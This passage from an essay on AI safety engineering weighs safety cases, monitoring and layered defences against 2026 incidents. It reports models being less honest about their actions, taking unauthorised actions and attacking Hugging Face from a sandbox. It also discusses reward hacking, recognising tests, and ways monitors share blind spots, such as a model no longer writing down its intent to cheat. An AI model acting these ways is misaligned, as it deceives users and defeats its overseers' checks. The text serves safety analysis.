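An agent can improve a score only if somebody has written the test. All three parts of the charge fit the case of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. After the incidents it found no single root cause, and it added tests for the behaviours it now knew about, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, but Anthropic explained this only after the fact, tentatively attributing it to changes in training.

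OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar sequence. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, changed the training, and added a monitor that follows the model's actions from start to finish.

OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. However, replaying old incidents can't show how the safeguards would handle new kinds of incident.

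One of the changes addressed a weakness that could cause many different failures. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long sessions, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. This fix isn't piecemeal in the critics' sense, even though OpenAI discovered the weakness through particular mistakes.

Success with one model also doesn't guarantee success with the next. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was less honest about what it had done and took actions that users hadn't authorised. The tests caught the problem before release, but only after OpenAI had trained the model.

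### What OpenAI wants to know before training continues

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for deciding whether reinforcement learning on a frontier model is safe. The guidelines are a step towards safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case must explain why the tests support the conclusion, which a list of passed tests does not do.

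According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They ask for several kinds of evidence:

- Reviews of the training data and grading, so that training doesn't reinforce reward hacking.
- Measurements of how often the model recognises that it is in a test, with thresholds that block further work.
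- Attacks on the sandbox and the surrounding systems by models from the training run itself.
- A live monitor that can alert a person and pause the run automatically.

Mowshowitz's summary adds worst-case tests of alignment, written dissents, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. It also includes an account of the remaining risks and the ability to return to an earlier version of the model.

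OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In saying so, OpenAI comes close to conceding that developers don't know where their fixes will stop working. Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but worries about "the enumeration pattern", presumably because a list of known risks leaves out the unknown ones. He doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

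OpenAI has already acted on some of these ideas. In August 2026, it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it assessed the model's behaviour in smaller runs. This approach uses small runs to forecast the result of a large one, and the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that such a forecast could overestimate how durable a suppression is.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four kinds of argument, one of which is that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. Suppressing a concept could support this argument. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't help with biological weapons because it lacks the knowledge. If training is going to continue, the safety case also needs a claim about relearning, such as that 10,000 more steps on the planned data won't restore the knowledge. The tests O'Brien and colleagues ran on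 filtered models are the right sort of evidence, but only for data and training settings similar to the ones they tested.

### Engineering before theory

LeCun's example of the steam engine is a fair reply to the complaint about trial and error. Engineers built and improved steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his analysis of them in 1824. Steam power is a large exception to the claim in McGrath's essay that technology typically advances together with fundamental science.

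The same history also shows what a theory can add. Thermodynamics limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 100 °C and 20 °C can never exceed about 21 per cent, whatever its design. No number of trials could have established this for engines that nobody had built. A developer who wants to know whether a suppression will withstand training that nobody has tried needs a result of the same kind.

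Engineers could also recover from their failures and learn from them. A columnist in Semafor's *View* compares today's AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and scientific progress to make safe. The column adds that people who fear losing control of AI think it is the first technology that doesn't let us learn this way. For many suppressed concepts, such as pirate speech, relearning does little harm. But if a developer releases a model's weights and the model then relearns something dangerous, nobody can recall the copies.

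Scaling laws, the exception that McGrath allows, are the strongest counterexample from within AI. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to a larger model. The usual form is

loss = floor + *A* ÷ (size of the model)^α

where the floor, *A* and α come from the measurements. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is 1.00 for the smallest model, 0.80 for one ten times as large and 0.64 for the next. Each tenfold increase removes a fifth of it, so the developer forecasts 0.51 for the model after that.

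The developer found this curve by trial and error and may not know why it has that shape, but can use it to make a prediction that the next training run can prove wrong. So engineering isn't piecemeal just because it relies on trial and error.

Suppressing a rare concept barely changes a model's average loss. If pirate speech makes up 0.1 per cent of the test text and suppressing it raises the loss on pirate speech by 0.5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. A useful curve for suppression would show how the number of steps needed to relearn a concept changes with model size and the share of relevant text. Rosati and colleagues' step counts could be points on such a curve if somebody repeated the same test on a series of models.

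### When several partial fixes are enough

Developers may not need a fix whose limits are known if they have several imperfect ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, designed so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm or raise an alarm. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, and that its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Even Mowshowitz, a critic, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, though he doubts that operational excellence will be enough for much more powerful ones.

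Whether layers are enough depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three measures each miss 10 per cent of failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. If they share a weakness and all miss the same failures, together they miss 10 per cent, no better than one measure alone.

Most real cases will lie between these extremes. Let *c* be the share of failures that every measure misses because of a common blind spot, and suppose that the measures are independent otherwise. With *n* measures, the share that gets past all of them is

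*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ, where *q* = (0.1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

This keeps the miss rate of each measure at 10 per cent.

| Common blind spot | Missed by three measures | Missed by four measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% of failures | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% of failures | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% of failures | 10% | 10% |

A shared blind spot of only 1 per cent makes the three measures fail about ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and a fourth measure with the same blind spot barely helps. Once several measures are in place, adding one with a different weakness helps more than adding another of the same kind.

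Shared weaknesses are easy to create by accident. A developer might use direct questions to suppress a concept, use them again to check the result, and train a monitor on the answers. A question that requires the model to combine several facts could then get past all three. Similarly, an alignment test and a live monitor may both depend on the model writing down its intention to cheat, so both get worse if it stops.

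Developers can check whether measures share a weakness by testing them all on the same known failures. If the measures are independent and each misses 10 per cent of 1,000 failures, any two should both miss about 10. If they both miss 60, they share a weakness. To confirm directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that three measures together miss less than 0.1 per cent, a developer would need about 3,000 known failures, none of which all three missed. These failures would also have to resemble later ones, which is the same difficulty Anthropic and OpenAI met with their tests.

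Even independent measures can lose their value if training rewards the failures that get past them. Suppose these failures make up 0.1 per cent of a model's answers, and each training step raises their odds by 1 per cent. After 700 steps, they make up about half.

Measures that play no part in training, such as a sandbox or a monitor whose alarms never reach the grader, are less exposed because they don't change the reward. OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders for the same reason. These measures can still share a blind spot, but training doesn't directly reward the model for finding it.
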